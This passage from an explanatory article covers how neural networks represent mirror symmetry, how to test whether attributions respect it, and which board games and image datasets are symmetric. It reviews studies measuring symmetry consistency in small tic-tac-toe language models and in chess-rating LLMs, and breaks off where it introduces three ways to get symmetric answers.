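# How neural networks represent mirror symmetry, and how to test whether mirror-image inputs receive equal relevance

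## Mirror symmetry, features and relevance: what is being tested

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Many of the tasks people train networks for have mirror symmetry, meaning that swapping left and right in the input either leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a predictable way. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. If X can win from a tic-tac-toe position, X can also win from its mirror image, but the winning move is in the mirrored square. An ordinary network does not start out with this symmetry, so each trained network has to be tested to find out whether it has learned it.

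Testing whether a model respects a known symmetry can reveal errors even when the right answers are hard to find. Nobody can look up the true value of a difficult chess position, but a position in which neither side can still castle has the same value as its left-right mirror image, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains. If a program rates the two differently, at least one rating is wrong. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* proposes such checks for systems whose decisions no human is skilled enough to grade.

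Methods that explain a network's output are even harder to check. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between faults in the network, faults in the explanation method and side effects of altering the data. Symmetry narrows down the possible causes. If a network demonstrably gives an image and its mirror image the same output but the two explanations do not match, a difference in output cannot be the cause of the mismatch.

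### Layers, activations and features

A network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The unit that computes one of these results is called a neuron, and the result for a given input is its activation. In an image classifier, the first layer takes the brightness of each pixel and the last returns a score for each label.

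A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve bending one way or a dog's snout, that a neuron or a direction in a layer's activations responds to. If h(x) is the list of all of a layer's activations on input x, a direction is another list v of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the feature is present. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that the pattern in the input can be highly nonlinear even when it corresponds to a straight direction in the activations.

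Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as polysemanticity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways, for neurons, directions, nodes in a circuit and, most often now, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

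Barez and colleagues also ask for more than a correlation. In their definition a feature's activation has to predict the concept and has to matter causally, so that pushing it up or down changes what the network does. A neuron that happens to be active whenever a dog faces left meets only half of that. (The literature on explanation methods also calls each individual pixel a feature. "Part of the input" is the safer phrase.)

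### The flip as a permutation

Take a row of four pixels, x = (x1, x2, x3, x4). Its mirror image, or flip, is (x4, x3, x2, x1). The same numbers appear in new places, so the flip is a permutation, and a matrix P with a single 1 in each row and column carries it out:

```
      0 0 0 1
P  =  0 0 1 0
      0 1 0 0
      1 0 0 0
```

Flipping twice restores the original row. In symbols PP = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything alone.

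A board works the same way once somebody writes it as a list. *Symmetry Alone Is Not an Ansatz* (2026) represents a tic-tac-toe position by nine values, −1 for a circle, 0 for an empty square and +1 for a cross. With the squares numbered row by row, the flip does this:

```
1 2 3         3 2 1
4 5 6    →    6 5 4
7 8 9         9 8 7
```

P is now a nine-by-nine matrix that swaps squares 1 and 3, 4 and 6, and 7 and 9, and leaves the grid's middle column in place. The matrix for a photograph is much larger but works the same way.

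Some inputs equal their own mirror image, such as the row (5, 2, 2, 5) or a board with a lone cross in the centre. For these self-mirrored inputs, Px = x.

The flip and the transformation that leaves an input unchanged form a symmetry group. A symmetry group is a set of reversible transformations in which applying one after another always gives a transformation in the set. The symmetry group of a square board has eight members: four rotations (including the rotation by zero degrees) and four reflections. An input's symmetry class, which mathematicians call its orbit, is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can turn it into.

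The size of the classes depends on the choice of group. The nine boards that hold a single cross fall into three classes under all eight transformations: the four corner boards, the four edge boards, and the centre board. Under the left-right flip alone they fall into six, because the flip moves a cross from the top left corner to the top right but never to the bottom row.

### Invariance and equivariance

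Write f(x) for the network's output on input x. The network is invariant under the flip if

f(Px) = f(x) for every input x.

An image label should behave like this, since "dog" is the right label for both versions of the photograph.

A recommended move should not stay the same. If the best move on a board is the top left corner, the best move on the mirrored board is the top right. Let f return nine scores, one for each square. The right demand is then f(Px) = Pf(x): mirror the board, and the scores change places in the same way. The general form is equivariance,

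f(Px) = Qf(x) for every input x,

where Q is a fixed transformation of the output. Q need not equal P. A network that looks at a road and returns a steering angle, positive for right and negative for left, should change the sign of the angle when the road is mirrored, which makes Q multiplication by −1. What gives the equation its force is that one and the same Q has to serve for every input. Invariance is the special case in which Q is the identity, as Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, point out.

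Move scores are better for testing equivariance than single chosen moves. On the empty board, x and Px are the same input, so an equivariant program must give the two top corners equal scores. If the program must choose a single move and chooses a corner, it breaks equivariance whichever corner it picks. Only a move in the middle column would satisfy equivariance, because the flip keeps that column in place.

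Trained systems can fall well short of the ideal. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. On boards related by a rotation or reflection, the models picked corresponding moves 56.7 percent of the time when the boards' symmetry class had been in the training data, and 57.7 percent when it had not. Boards with several equally good moves may account for part of the shortfall, but they would not explain why training on a class made so little difference.

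The same equation can be applied to a layer's activations h(x), where h(Px) = Qh(x) means that flipping the input transforms the activations in one fixed way. If this holds at every layer, the network is layerwise equivariant. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that with ReLU the Q of a hidden layer can only be a permutation, apart from a positive rescaling of the neurons. So each neuron in such a network either has a partner that responds to the mirror image of what it responds to, or responds equally to an input and its mirror image. Two features related in the way these partners are form a mirrored pair.

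### Attribution and the baseline

The relevance, or attribution, of each part of the input is a score for how much that part contributed to the output. These scores form a relevance map when arranged in the shape of the input, so the map for a photograph is also an image.

Saying that a pixel contributed to the output only makes sense relative to some alternative. Many methods therefore compare the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of anything to see. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. If f only adds up weighted pixels, the contribution of pixel i is clearly its weight times (xi − x′i). Real networks are not simple sums, and although many methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), this doesn't determine how to divide the total among the pixels.

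Respectable methods differ on whether two inputs with interchangeable roles in a function should receive equal relevance, so the question remains open. One example is the function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of the function along the straight line from baseline to input and attributes the whole rise to x1. A method from economics, due to Shapley and Shubik, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over the possible orders and attributes half the rise to each input.

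### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Does the network respect mirror symmetry?" can mean any of these:

- Does the network give mirror images the same answer, or the mirrored one?
- Do its features come in mirrored pairs?
- Can it detect that an input is itself symmetric?
- Does relevance fall equally on mirrored parts of the input?

**Equal answers and mirrored pairs.** A network can give equal answers with no mirrored pair anywhere inside it. The smallest example in Bökman and Kahl has two input pixels and one hidden neuron, which reads only the left pixel, and the final weight is zero. The output is always zero, so it is trivially invariant, but the neuron has no partner for the right pixel. (The example is also a warning about invariance as a mark of quality, since a network that has learned nothing at all can have it.)

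They also describe a more realistic case, in which every image in a collection contains some shape in both orientations, such as "<" and ">". A network that recognises only "<" gives the same answer for each of these images and its mirror image, so it would pass any test drawn from that collection. But flipping an image that contains "<" but not ">" would change the network's answer.

A network with mirrored pairs of neurons can still give different outputs for an input and its mirror image. Suppose the input is a row of four pixels, one neuron computes ReLU(x1), and its mirrored partner computes ReLU(x4). If the output is twice the first neuron plus the second, the row (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 2 and its mirror image gives 1. For the outputs to match, the later weights must also treat the two neurons alike. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020)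 describes an image classifier whose later weights roughly do this, with detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads feeding a detector for dog heads facing either way.

**Detecting symmetry.** A network that adds up the four pixels is invariant to mirroring, because the order of the pixels does not affect their sum. But it cannot distinguish the symmetric row (1, 0, 0, 1) from the asymmetric row (1, 1, 0, 0), since both add up to 2. Detecting symmetry requires comparing the two halves, for instance with |x1 − x4| + |x2 − x3|, which is zero exactly when the row is its own mirror image. Learning to recognise objects does not give a network this ability. In *Recurrent connections facilitate symmetry perception in deep networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2022) took networks trained for object recognition, kept their layers fixed and trained a new final stage to sort symmetric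 from non-symmetric patterns, with poor results.

In the other direction, the independence is only partial. A perfect symmetry detector's output must be invariant to mirroring, because an input is symmetric whenever its mirror image is. The network's other outputs need not be invariant, since one of them could equal the brightness of x1.

**Equal relevance.** Mirror-image positions can rightly receive unequal relevance even when the function is mirror-invariant. For f(x) = x1 + x4, a black baseline and the row (1, 0, 0, 3), the left end contributes 1 and the right end 3, so their scores should differ. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses a sum of this kind to separate two conditions. The weak condition requires equal scores only when the swap leaves the input unchanged, as with (2, 0, 0, 2). Sundararajan and colleagues also require the swap to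 leave the baseline unchanged. The strong condition requires equal scores on every input, as long as the function is symmetric.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the strong demand contradicts three other common requirements: completeness, a zero score for any part that never affects the output, and the rule that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Their proof uses a function that adds 1 if the left pixel passes a threshold and another 1 if the right pixel does. Neither pixel passes in the baseline, and only the left one passes in the input. Each term of the function depends on a single pixel, so the three requirements fix the scores at 1 for the left and 0 for the right, while the strong demand requires 1/2 for each.

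For inputs that are not symmetric, the sensible requirement is that mirroring the input should mirror its relevance map. If R(x) is the relevance map of input x and P is the mirror operation, this means R(Px) = PR(x). In the example above, (1, 0, 0, 3) becomes (3, 0, 0, 1), and its scores are reversed in the same way. For a self-mirrored input, Px = x, so the requirement gives R(x) = PR(x), which means mirrored positions receive equal relevance.

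Even when a network is invariant, whether mirror-image inputs receive corresponding relevance maps depends on the baseline and the attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that its method produces corresponding maps if the baseline is transformed along with the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, give an example in which an invariant network assigns exactly the same probability of "T-shirt" to a clothing image and a transformed copy, but the attribution method Gradient SHAP produces relevance maps that do not correspond.

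Some methods also depend on the network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues note that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the input, can give different maps for two networks whose outputs always agree. For a method of this family, *HiLRP* (2026) proves that transforming the input transforms the map in the same way if every layer respects the transformation and the output score stays the same. If the layers don't meet that condition, an asymmetric map may reflect asymmetry inside the network even when its outputs are perfectly symmetric, so it would be premature to blame the method.

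Equal relevance does not guarantee that a row and its mirror image get the same output. Let f(x) = x1 + x4², again with a black baseline. On the symmetric row (1, 0, 0, 1), the two ends contribute 1 each. But f gives ½ for the row (½, 0, 0, 0) and ¼ for its mirror image, (0, 0, 0, ½).

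## Deciding which mirror symmetry the task has

Treating mirror images differently is a fault in a network only if the images are equivalent in the task. A chess program may be correct to rate a position and its mirror image differently, because the king can castle in one and not in the other. So before testing a network, a tester has to work out which transformations produce equivalent inputs for the task.

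The rules of a board game determine which mirror symmetry it has. A transformation is a symmetry of the game if it keeps legal moves legal and illegal moves illegal, and leaves the result of every finished game unchanged. Any game played from a position can then be matched, move for move, by a game from the transformed position that ends in the same result, so the two positions have the same value under best play. This holds even if the game's opening position is not symmetric.

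### Board games

The table lists the transformations that preserve a position's value to the player whose turn it is. The last column lists those that preserve this value when the players also swap pieces and the turn passes. "All eight" refers to the square's rotations and reflections, and a half turn is a rotation by 180 degrees.

| Game | Without exchanging the players | With the players exchanged |
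|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Othello, Quixo | all eight | all eight |
| Go | all eight | all eight, apart from komi |
| Connect Four | left-right flip | board left alone, left-right flip |
| Chess, no pawns or castling rights | all eight | all eight |
| Chess, pawns but no castling rights | left-right flip | up-down flip, half turn |
| Chess, with castling rights | none | up-down flip |
| Breakthrough | left-right flip | up-down flip, half turn |
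| Hex | half turn | reflection across either diagonal |
| Tablut | all eight | none |

*General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) counts all eight symmetries of the square board for tic-tac-toe. Go has the same eight, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier Go programs trained on all eight versions of each position. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) did the same for Othello.

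In Othello, though, every game starts with two white and two black discs placed diagonally in the centre, and the left-right flip swaps their colours. Discs never leave the board, so this flipped start can't occur later in a game either. It has the same value as the ordinary start, but a network trained only on real games has never received it as input.

In Connect Four, discs fall to the bottom of the column, so the left-right flip is the only symmetry. *BRExIt* (2022) describes this flip as swapping columns 1, 2 and 3 with columns 7, 6 and 5. The probabilities of choosing each column swap in the same way, and the value of the position stays the same.

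**Chess.** The symmetries of chess depend on the position. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* says that the orientation of the board matters because pawns move in only one direction and a king can castle with a rook that is still in its original place. Pawns rule out the rotations and the up-down flip, but not the left-right flip, since they move and capture the same way on both sides. Castling breaks the left-right symmetry because the flip moves the king from its starting square on the e-file to the d-file, where standard castling is impossible. Once both sides have lost the right to castle, the left-right symmetry holds.

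Castling is easy to overlook when building a mirrored test set. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which tested language models on mirrored chess positions, 349 of the 500 original positions had castling rights that the mirrored ones lacked. The researchers kept only pairs that the chess engine Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of each other, so these positions and their mirror images are roughly equivalent. A small difference in a model's ratings for such a pair is not necessarily an error. Using only positions in which neither side can castle is cleaner.

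The tester also has to transform the output correctly. The chess program AlphaZero returns a score for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving, most of which are a compass direction and a distance. Mirroring only the squares would leave a north-east move pointing north-east when it should now point north-west. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll, 2020) identifies this problem. In the equivariance equation, f(Px) = Qf(x), Q has to exchange east and west as well as mirror the squares, or a perfectly equivariant network would fail the test.

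In Breakthrough, each player starts with two rows of pawns, which move straight or diagonally forward and capture only diagonally (*Compressed Game Solving*, 2024). A player wins by reaching the far row or capturing every enemy pawn. These rules don't distinguish left from right, and the opening position is its own mirror image, so the left-right flip is a valid symmetry throughout the game. Soemers, Piette and colleagues point out in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) that rotated or vertically reflected patterns keep their meaning only if the colours change too.

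In Hex, players take turns filling cells on a diamond-shaped board. One tries to connect the north-east side to the south-west side, and the other the north-west side to the south-east side. A left-right flip therefore lines up each player's pieces with the opponent's goal. A half turn preserves both goals because it only swaps each player's own two sides. Hex has no mirror symmetry of its own, so a network that rates a position and its mirror image differently may well be right about both.

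### Exchanging the players

In many games the two players have the same abilities and goals, so exchanging them is a further symmetry. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) describes this exchange for Quixo, a relative of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Every X becomes an O, every O becomes an X, and the turn passes to the other player. A Quixo board doesn't show whose turn it is, so the input must include it. In tic-tac-toe the number of marks shows whose turn it is, but if X always starts, the exchange turns a board with a single X into a board with a single O, which never occurs in play.

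For chess, *Beyond Accuracy* reflects the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, passes the turn, and swaps the two sides' castling rights. The kings stay on their files, so this works even when castling is still possible. If a program that scores positions for White gives 25 centipawns before the transformation, it should give −25 afterwards. A program that scores positions for the player to move should give the same number both times. A tester who confuses the two conventions will report false failures.

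Hex has mirror symmetry only if the colours are swapped when the board is reflected. *Neurohex* (2016) trained a network to play only as White. When the program has to play Black, it reflects the board across a diagonal and swaps the colours. In Go, swapping the colours is only approximately a symmetry, because White usually receives extra points, called komi, for moving second.

Games with unequal sides lack colour-swap symmetry. In the version of Tablut used in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026), 16 attackers try to capture a king while eight defenders try to escort him to a corner. Swapping the colours would not produce an equivalent position, since the two sides have different tasks. Lees and Matiisen's network has separate outputs for attacker and defender. The board is still symmetric, and they trained on randomly rotated positions. Soemers and colleagues mention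 hunt games as another example, and add that it isn't clear how to swap colours in games with more than two players.

### Photographs and their mirror images

No set of rules determines whether photographs are mirror-symmetric, but a tester can measure whether a collection of them is. In *Visual Chirality* (2020), Lin, Sun and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs from their mirror images. (Chirality, or handedness, means differing from one's mirror image.) They took 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, set 5,000 aside for testing, and made a mirrored copy of each. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that had already been trained to recognise objects, hoping this would direct it towards visible content and away from invisible traces of image processing. Putting each photograph and its copy in the same training batch significantly improved the results.

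Guessing would give 50 percent. The networks reached the following accuracies on the Instagram test photographs and on a more general collection from Flickr:

| Training photographs | Preparation | Instagram | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | shrunk to a fixed size | 92% | 57% |
| All | random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | random crops | 74% | 55% |

The 92 percent is misleading. Heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to the network's answers often highlighted the corners of the images, where JPEG compression leaves traces. JPEG divides an image into square blocks, starting from the top left corner, so any incomplete blocks end up on the right. Lin and colleagues show that, for any processing step J and the flip P, symmetric data stay symmetric whenever JP = PJ, meaning that the order of processing and flipping makes no difference.

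Random cropping removes the asymmetry that JPEG introduces on its own, but not the asymmetry that JPEG introduces together with demosaicing, the step in which a camera fills in each pixel's missing colours. Some of the remaining 80 percent may therefore come from the camera rather than the scene.

Much of it clearly comes from the scene. Text was the strongest cue. Without text, the heatmaps highlighted shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side; watches, which people typically wear on the left wrist; and phones and shirt pockets. A network trained on portraits reached 81 percent accuracy, and 60 percent on a separate collection of faces. In the portraits, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked more towards the left. The drop in accuracy suggests that part of the cue was specific to the original collection,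 possibly because the face detector used to assemble it favoured one orientation.

The same experiment works as a general test. If p(x) is the probability of drawing image x from the data, mirror symmetry of the data means

p(Px) = p(x) for every image x.

If the data are mirror-symmetric, no classifier can tell originals from mirrored copies with better than 50 percent accuracy in the long run, because each image is equally likely to be either. So accuracy reliably above 50 percent on held-out images shows that the data are not mirror-symmetric. Accuracy of 50 percent is weaker evidence that they are symmetric, since a better classifier might still find a cue.

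Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, turn this into a procedure for any finite symmetry group:

1. Split the data randomly into two halves.
2. Leave one half alone, and apply a randomly chosen member of the group to each example in the other half.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two halves apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples prepared in the same way.

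The random choice sometimes leaves an example unchanged, which limits the accuracy. If every example originally appears in only one of its |G| possible orientations, where |G| is the size of the group, the best possible accuracy is 1 − 1/(2|G|). This is 87.5 percent for the four rotations of handwritten digits, where the classifier reached 86.9 percent, and 75 percent for the flip. Lin and colleagues always flipped the copy, so their limit is 100 percent and accuracies from the two designs can't be compared directly. An ideal classifier would exceed 50 percent by twice as much in their design, so 80 percent there corresponds to 65 percent with the random choice.

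### Symmetric labels and asymmetric data

The labels are mirror-symmetric if an image and its mirror image always have the same correct label. This can be true even when the data are not symmetric, meaning that one of the two images is more common than the other. For example, a photograph of a dog in front of a shop sign is still labeled "dog" when mirrored, but photographs with backward writing are rare.

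Conversely, Lin and colleagues point out that left and right hands appear about equally often in photographs, so a collection of hand pictures can be close to mirror-symmetric even though each hand differs from its mirror image. If the task is to say which hand is in the picture, flipping a picture always changes its label. A classifier trained to detect flipped images could score 50 percent on this collection, but it would still be wrong to require the same answer for a picture and its mirror image.

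The labels determine whether a network's answers should match, and asymmetric data can help explain why they don't. *Beyond Accuracy* also rotated 500 chess positions without pawns by a half turn, which preserves their value if neither side can castle. None of the six language models gave the original and rotated positions ratings within 300 centipawns of each other in more than 10.6 percent of the pairs. They often labeled the rotated positions illegal, in many cases citing a nonexistent second king. The researchers suspect that the models had learned the usual written form of chess positions, with Black's home rows first. The original positions were unusual too, but the six models together produced only 355 refusals to rate them, compared with 1,367 after rotation.

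Making the data symmetric can reduce accuracy, even if the labels are already symmetric. Lawrence and colleagues tested this with rotations of ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of objects such as furniture. A network trained on the objects in their usual orientation classified 78 percent of them correctly, but only 17 percent after random rotation. Training on rotated copies raised accuracy on rotated objects to 62 percent, but lowered accuracy on objects in their usual orientation to about the same level, because the network could no longer use orientation as a clue to the category. The data for small molecules were also strongly aligned, but orientation was little help in predicting their chemical properties, so training on rotated copies improved predictions for most properties or did little harm.

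A clue of this kind can also justify a difference between the scores for an image and its mirror image. Suppose a blurred band on a wrist looks equally like a watch and a bracelet, and both are equally common. If people wear 80 percent of watches but only 50 percent of bracelets on the left wrist, the probability that a band on the left wrist is a watch is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. In the mirrored photograph, the band appears on the right wrist, and the probability drops to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent. A network that outputs these two probabilities makes the best use of the evidence, even though mirroring doesn't change what the object is. Unequal scores are therefore much stronger evidence of a fault when the image leaves no doubt about the label.

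## Testing whether the network's answers respect the symmetry

The most direct test needs no access to the network's weights. Take a board b and a symmetry g of the game, such as the left-right flip. Ask the program for a move on b and for a move on the transformed board gb. The two moves match if

move(gb) = g(move(b)),

where g on the right carries the chosen square to its transformed place. Repeat this for many pairs of boards and count how often the moves match. An equivariant program scores 100 percent.

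### Ties and easy boards

A perfect player can fail this test, for the same reason that a single opening move on the empty board can break equivariance. Suppose X has taken the centre of a tic-tac-toe board and O is to move. With best play from both sides afterwards, O draws by replying in any corner and loses by replying on an edge. All eight rotations and reflections leave this board unchanged, so a deterministic program plays the same corner every time, for example the top left. Doing nothing and reflecting across the diagonal through that corner are the only transformations that keep it in place. The program therefore fails for the other six, and it would fail for six whichever corner it chose.

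Ties are less of a problem on a board with no symmetry of its own, because a program could break them in corresponding ways on b and gb. A mismatch on such a board is therefore a real departure from equivariance, but it may not weaken play, since both moves can be equally good.

Restricting the test to boards with one best move solves the problem. If m is the only best move on b, then g(m) is the only best move on gb, so a perfect player always passes. If g also leaves b unchanged, then m and g(m) must be the same square, because b has only one best move. For a flip, that square lies on the axis of reflection.

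Which boards qualify depends on how the tester scores moves. Nagar and Tan give faster wins a higher score, so a board with an immediate win and a slower one has a single best move. If the scores only distinguished wins, draws and losses, those two moves would tie.

Even on these boards, a high score doesn't show that the program uses symmetry. A program that looked up every board in a table of best moves would score 100 percent. A board with one empty square allows only one move, so any program that plays legally passes the test there. If a program finds the best move on a fraction a of the paired boards, it is right on both boards in at least 2a − 1 of the pairs. At 90 percent accuracy, the moves therefore match in at least 80 percent of pairs, however the program chooses them. Mistakes are better evidence, because an equivariant program that errs on b makes the corresponding error on gb,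 while a program that treats the two boards as unrelated would do so only by coincidence.

The other way around ties is to compare move probabilities. If π(m | b) is the probability that the program gives to move m on board b, equivariance requires

π(g(m) | gb) = π(m | b) for every move m.

The violation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sides, and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose that, with X in the centre, a program gives 28 percent to the top left corner and 24 percent to each of the other corners. The violation under the left-right flip is only 0.04, but the program would completely fail a test that looked only at its favourite move.

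The test should compare the program's move probabilities rather than single moves drawn at random from them. A program that gives each corner 25 percent is perfectly equivariant on this board, but two moves drawn from it match only a quarter of the time. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it moves has no single list of move probabilities to read off, so the tester has to run it many times on each board and compare how often it picks each move.

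### Small language models playing tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to test completely. Nagar and Tan sort its 5,478 reachable positions, 958 of which are finished games, into 765 symmetry classes. Of these classes, 612 contain eight boards, 141 contain four, and the other 12 contain one or two. To find a board's class, they write out its eight transformed versions as lists of numbers and keep the list that comes first in order, which is the same for every board in the class.

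Three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.2, were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. Training rewarded legal moves, correct formatting and, in the main experiments, best moves.

A random division into training and test boards can't show whether a model generalises to new symmetry classes. With 80 percent of the boards in training, the chance that a board from a class of eight has none of its seven relatives there is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Every one of the 549 test boards in the random split did have a relative in training. Nagar and Tan therefore also trained models on a split that puts each class entirely on one side. The results for the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were:

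| Boards tested | Pairs | Matching moves | Matching moves, one best move per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-class split, classes used in training | 1,484 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Whole-class split, unseen classes | 653 | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Random split, all boards | 2,119 | 56.1% | 60.5% |

A class of eight boards contains 28 pairs, so these counts cover only a small part of the possible pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 54.2 to 59.2 for trained classes and 53.9 to 61.5 for unseen classes, so the two overlap almost completely. Removing ties raised the scores by only three to five points, so ties explain little of the shortfall.

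Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not use symmetry. Their results rule out an equivariant model, but the model could still use symmetry to some extent. The model trained on the random split found the best move on about 62 percent of boards with a single best move. If its success on a board were independent of its success on the transformed board, both answers would be right in about 0.62², or 38 percent, of pairs. The answers actually matched in 60.5 percent of pairs, and pairs with matching wrong answers probably don't account for the whole difference. Part of it must come from positions that are easy in any orientation, because accuracy was 89 percent on boards with one or two legal moves and 64 percent on boards with five or more. A comparison within each level of difficulty would show whether symmetry explains any of the rest.

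Nagar and Tan also looked for symmetry in the model's activations. They passed these through sparse autoencoders trained on general text, then used t-SNE, which places similar items near each other, to lay the boards out in two dimensions. For each board property, they calculated an F statistic along the layout's main axis. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

In layer 12, training raised F for game progression (early, middle or late) from 274 to 2,330, while F for symmetry class fell from 26 to 12. Nagar and Tan describe symmetry as staying at noise level.

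However, the F values of 2,330 for stage and 12 for symmetry class overstate the contrast between them. F divides the variation between groups by roughly the number of groups, and there are 765 symmetry classes but only three stages of the game. All boards in a class have the same number of marks and so belong to the same stage, which means that class must predict a board's place on the axis at least as well as stage does. If the calculation used all 765 classes, an F of 12 would mean that class accounts for about 66 percent of the variation along the axis, compared with 46 percent for stage.

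The direction of change during training is better evidence. A second measure, which corrects for chance, compares the groups with clusters of nearby boards. It rose from 0.13 to 0.22 for game progression and fell from 0.13 to 0.07 for symmetry class. So training made game progression more prominent in this layer, but not symmetry.

A separate test used the raw activations, without the autoencoder or the two-dimensional layout. It compared the similarity of activations for two boards from the same symmetry class with that for two unrelated boards from the same stage of the game. A score of 0.5 means that related pairs are no more similar than unrelated ones, and 1 means that they are always more similar. The score was 0.70 both before and after training.

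That is above chance, but Nagar and Tan caution that it partly reflects shared piece counts and line patterns. The middle stage, for example, covers boards with four to six marks, so two unrelated boards from this stage can differ in their number of marks, while related boards always have the same number. A stricter test would use unrelated boards with the same numbers of Xs and Os. The evidence that reinforcement learning added no sensitivity to symmetry is stronger than the evidence that the model had any to begin with.

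It is also unclear how much the middle layers affect the choice of move. Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one opposing piece and have different best moves. When they copied the activations for one board into the model's run on the other at layer 25 of 28, the model played the first board's best move in 66 pairs, up from 10 without copying. Copying them at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour. Weak symmetry in layer 12 therefore doesn't by itself explain why the moves don't match.

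The study covers only small models, one training method and one game. The training reward never depended on whether moves matched across boards, so training did not directly encourage consistency. Nagar and Tan read the activations only at the end of the prompt and in 11 of the 28 layers, so they could have missed symmetry that appears elsewhere or while the model writes out its reasoning. They make no claim about the largest language models.

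Some of the failures may come from models misreading the board rather than misjudging the position. The models normally received the position in words. When they received it as a board drawn in text characters instead, the best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 percent.

### Chess positions turned by 180 degrees

The same difficulty shows up in chess. *Beyond Accuracy* asked language models to rate positions instead of choosing moves, which avoids ties. To make the 500 original positions for the half-turn test, the researchers played random legal moves from the starting position and then removed all the pawns. Each of six models from 2025 rated each position once, in centipawns from White's point of view.

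The table compares these results with the same models' results on 500 pairs of left-right mirror images. "Consistent" means the two ratings differ by at most 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. The number of pairs used to calculate each mean is in brackets.

| Model | Half turn: consistent | Half turn: mean gap | Mirror: consistent | Mirror: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 2,531 (366) | 73.2% | 181 (486) |
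| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 627 (48) | 65.2% | 196 (401) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 855 (50) | 27.2% | 747 (274) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 997 (32) | 76.0% | 235 (469) |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 726 (87) | 71.0% | 95 (390) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 1,047 (104) | 42.8% | 517 (354) |

The mean gaps for the half turn are misleading because they include only pairs in which the model gave both positions an ordinary rating, and the models differed greatly in how often they did so. GPT-5.1 has by far the largest mean gap, but its mean covers 366 pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's much smaller one covers 48. In 274 other pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least one position a score so extreme that it implies a forced mate, and in the remaining 178 it did not rate at least one position. The share of all 500 pairs with consistent ratings is the fairer measure, and every model failed on it.

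*Beyond Accuracy* suggests that the half turn may have been so much harder than the flip because the models received each position as a line of text listing the board row by row. A left-right flip reverses the order within each row, and a half turn also reverses the order of the rows. The pawns could also explain some of the difference. Only the flipped positions still had them, so their text looked more like that of ordinary games.

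Castling was possible in 223 of the 500 original positions and in none of the rotated ones. But the researchers applied the same 80-centipawn Stockfish filter as for the mirrored pairs, so castling can't explain failure on about 90 percent or more of the pairs.

Consistency has to be judged together with accuracy, because a program that rated every position 0 would be perfectly consistent. In this study, the models' ranking by average consistency, excluding the half turn, matched their ranking by agreement with Stockfish, except that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the top two places.

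Conventional chess engines can fail such tests too. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a study by Méndez and colleagues that found inconsistent Stockfish ratings in a set of more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced the inconsistencies at the original search depth of ten half-moves, but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. Deep search can hide asymmetry in the evaluation it relies on, so it is better to test a game-playing network directly, without search.

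### Three ways to get symmetric answers

Builders of game-playing systems have three main ways to make the answers more symmetric:

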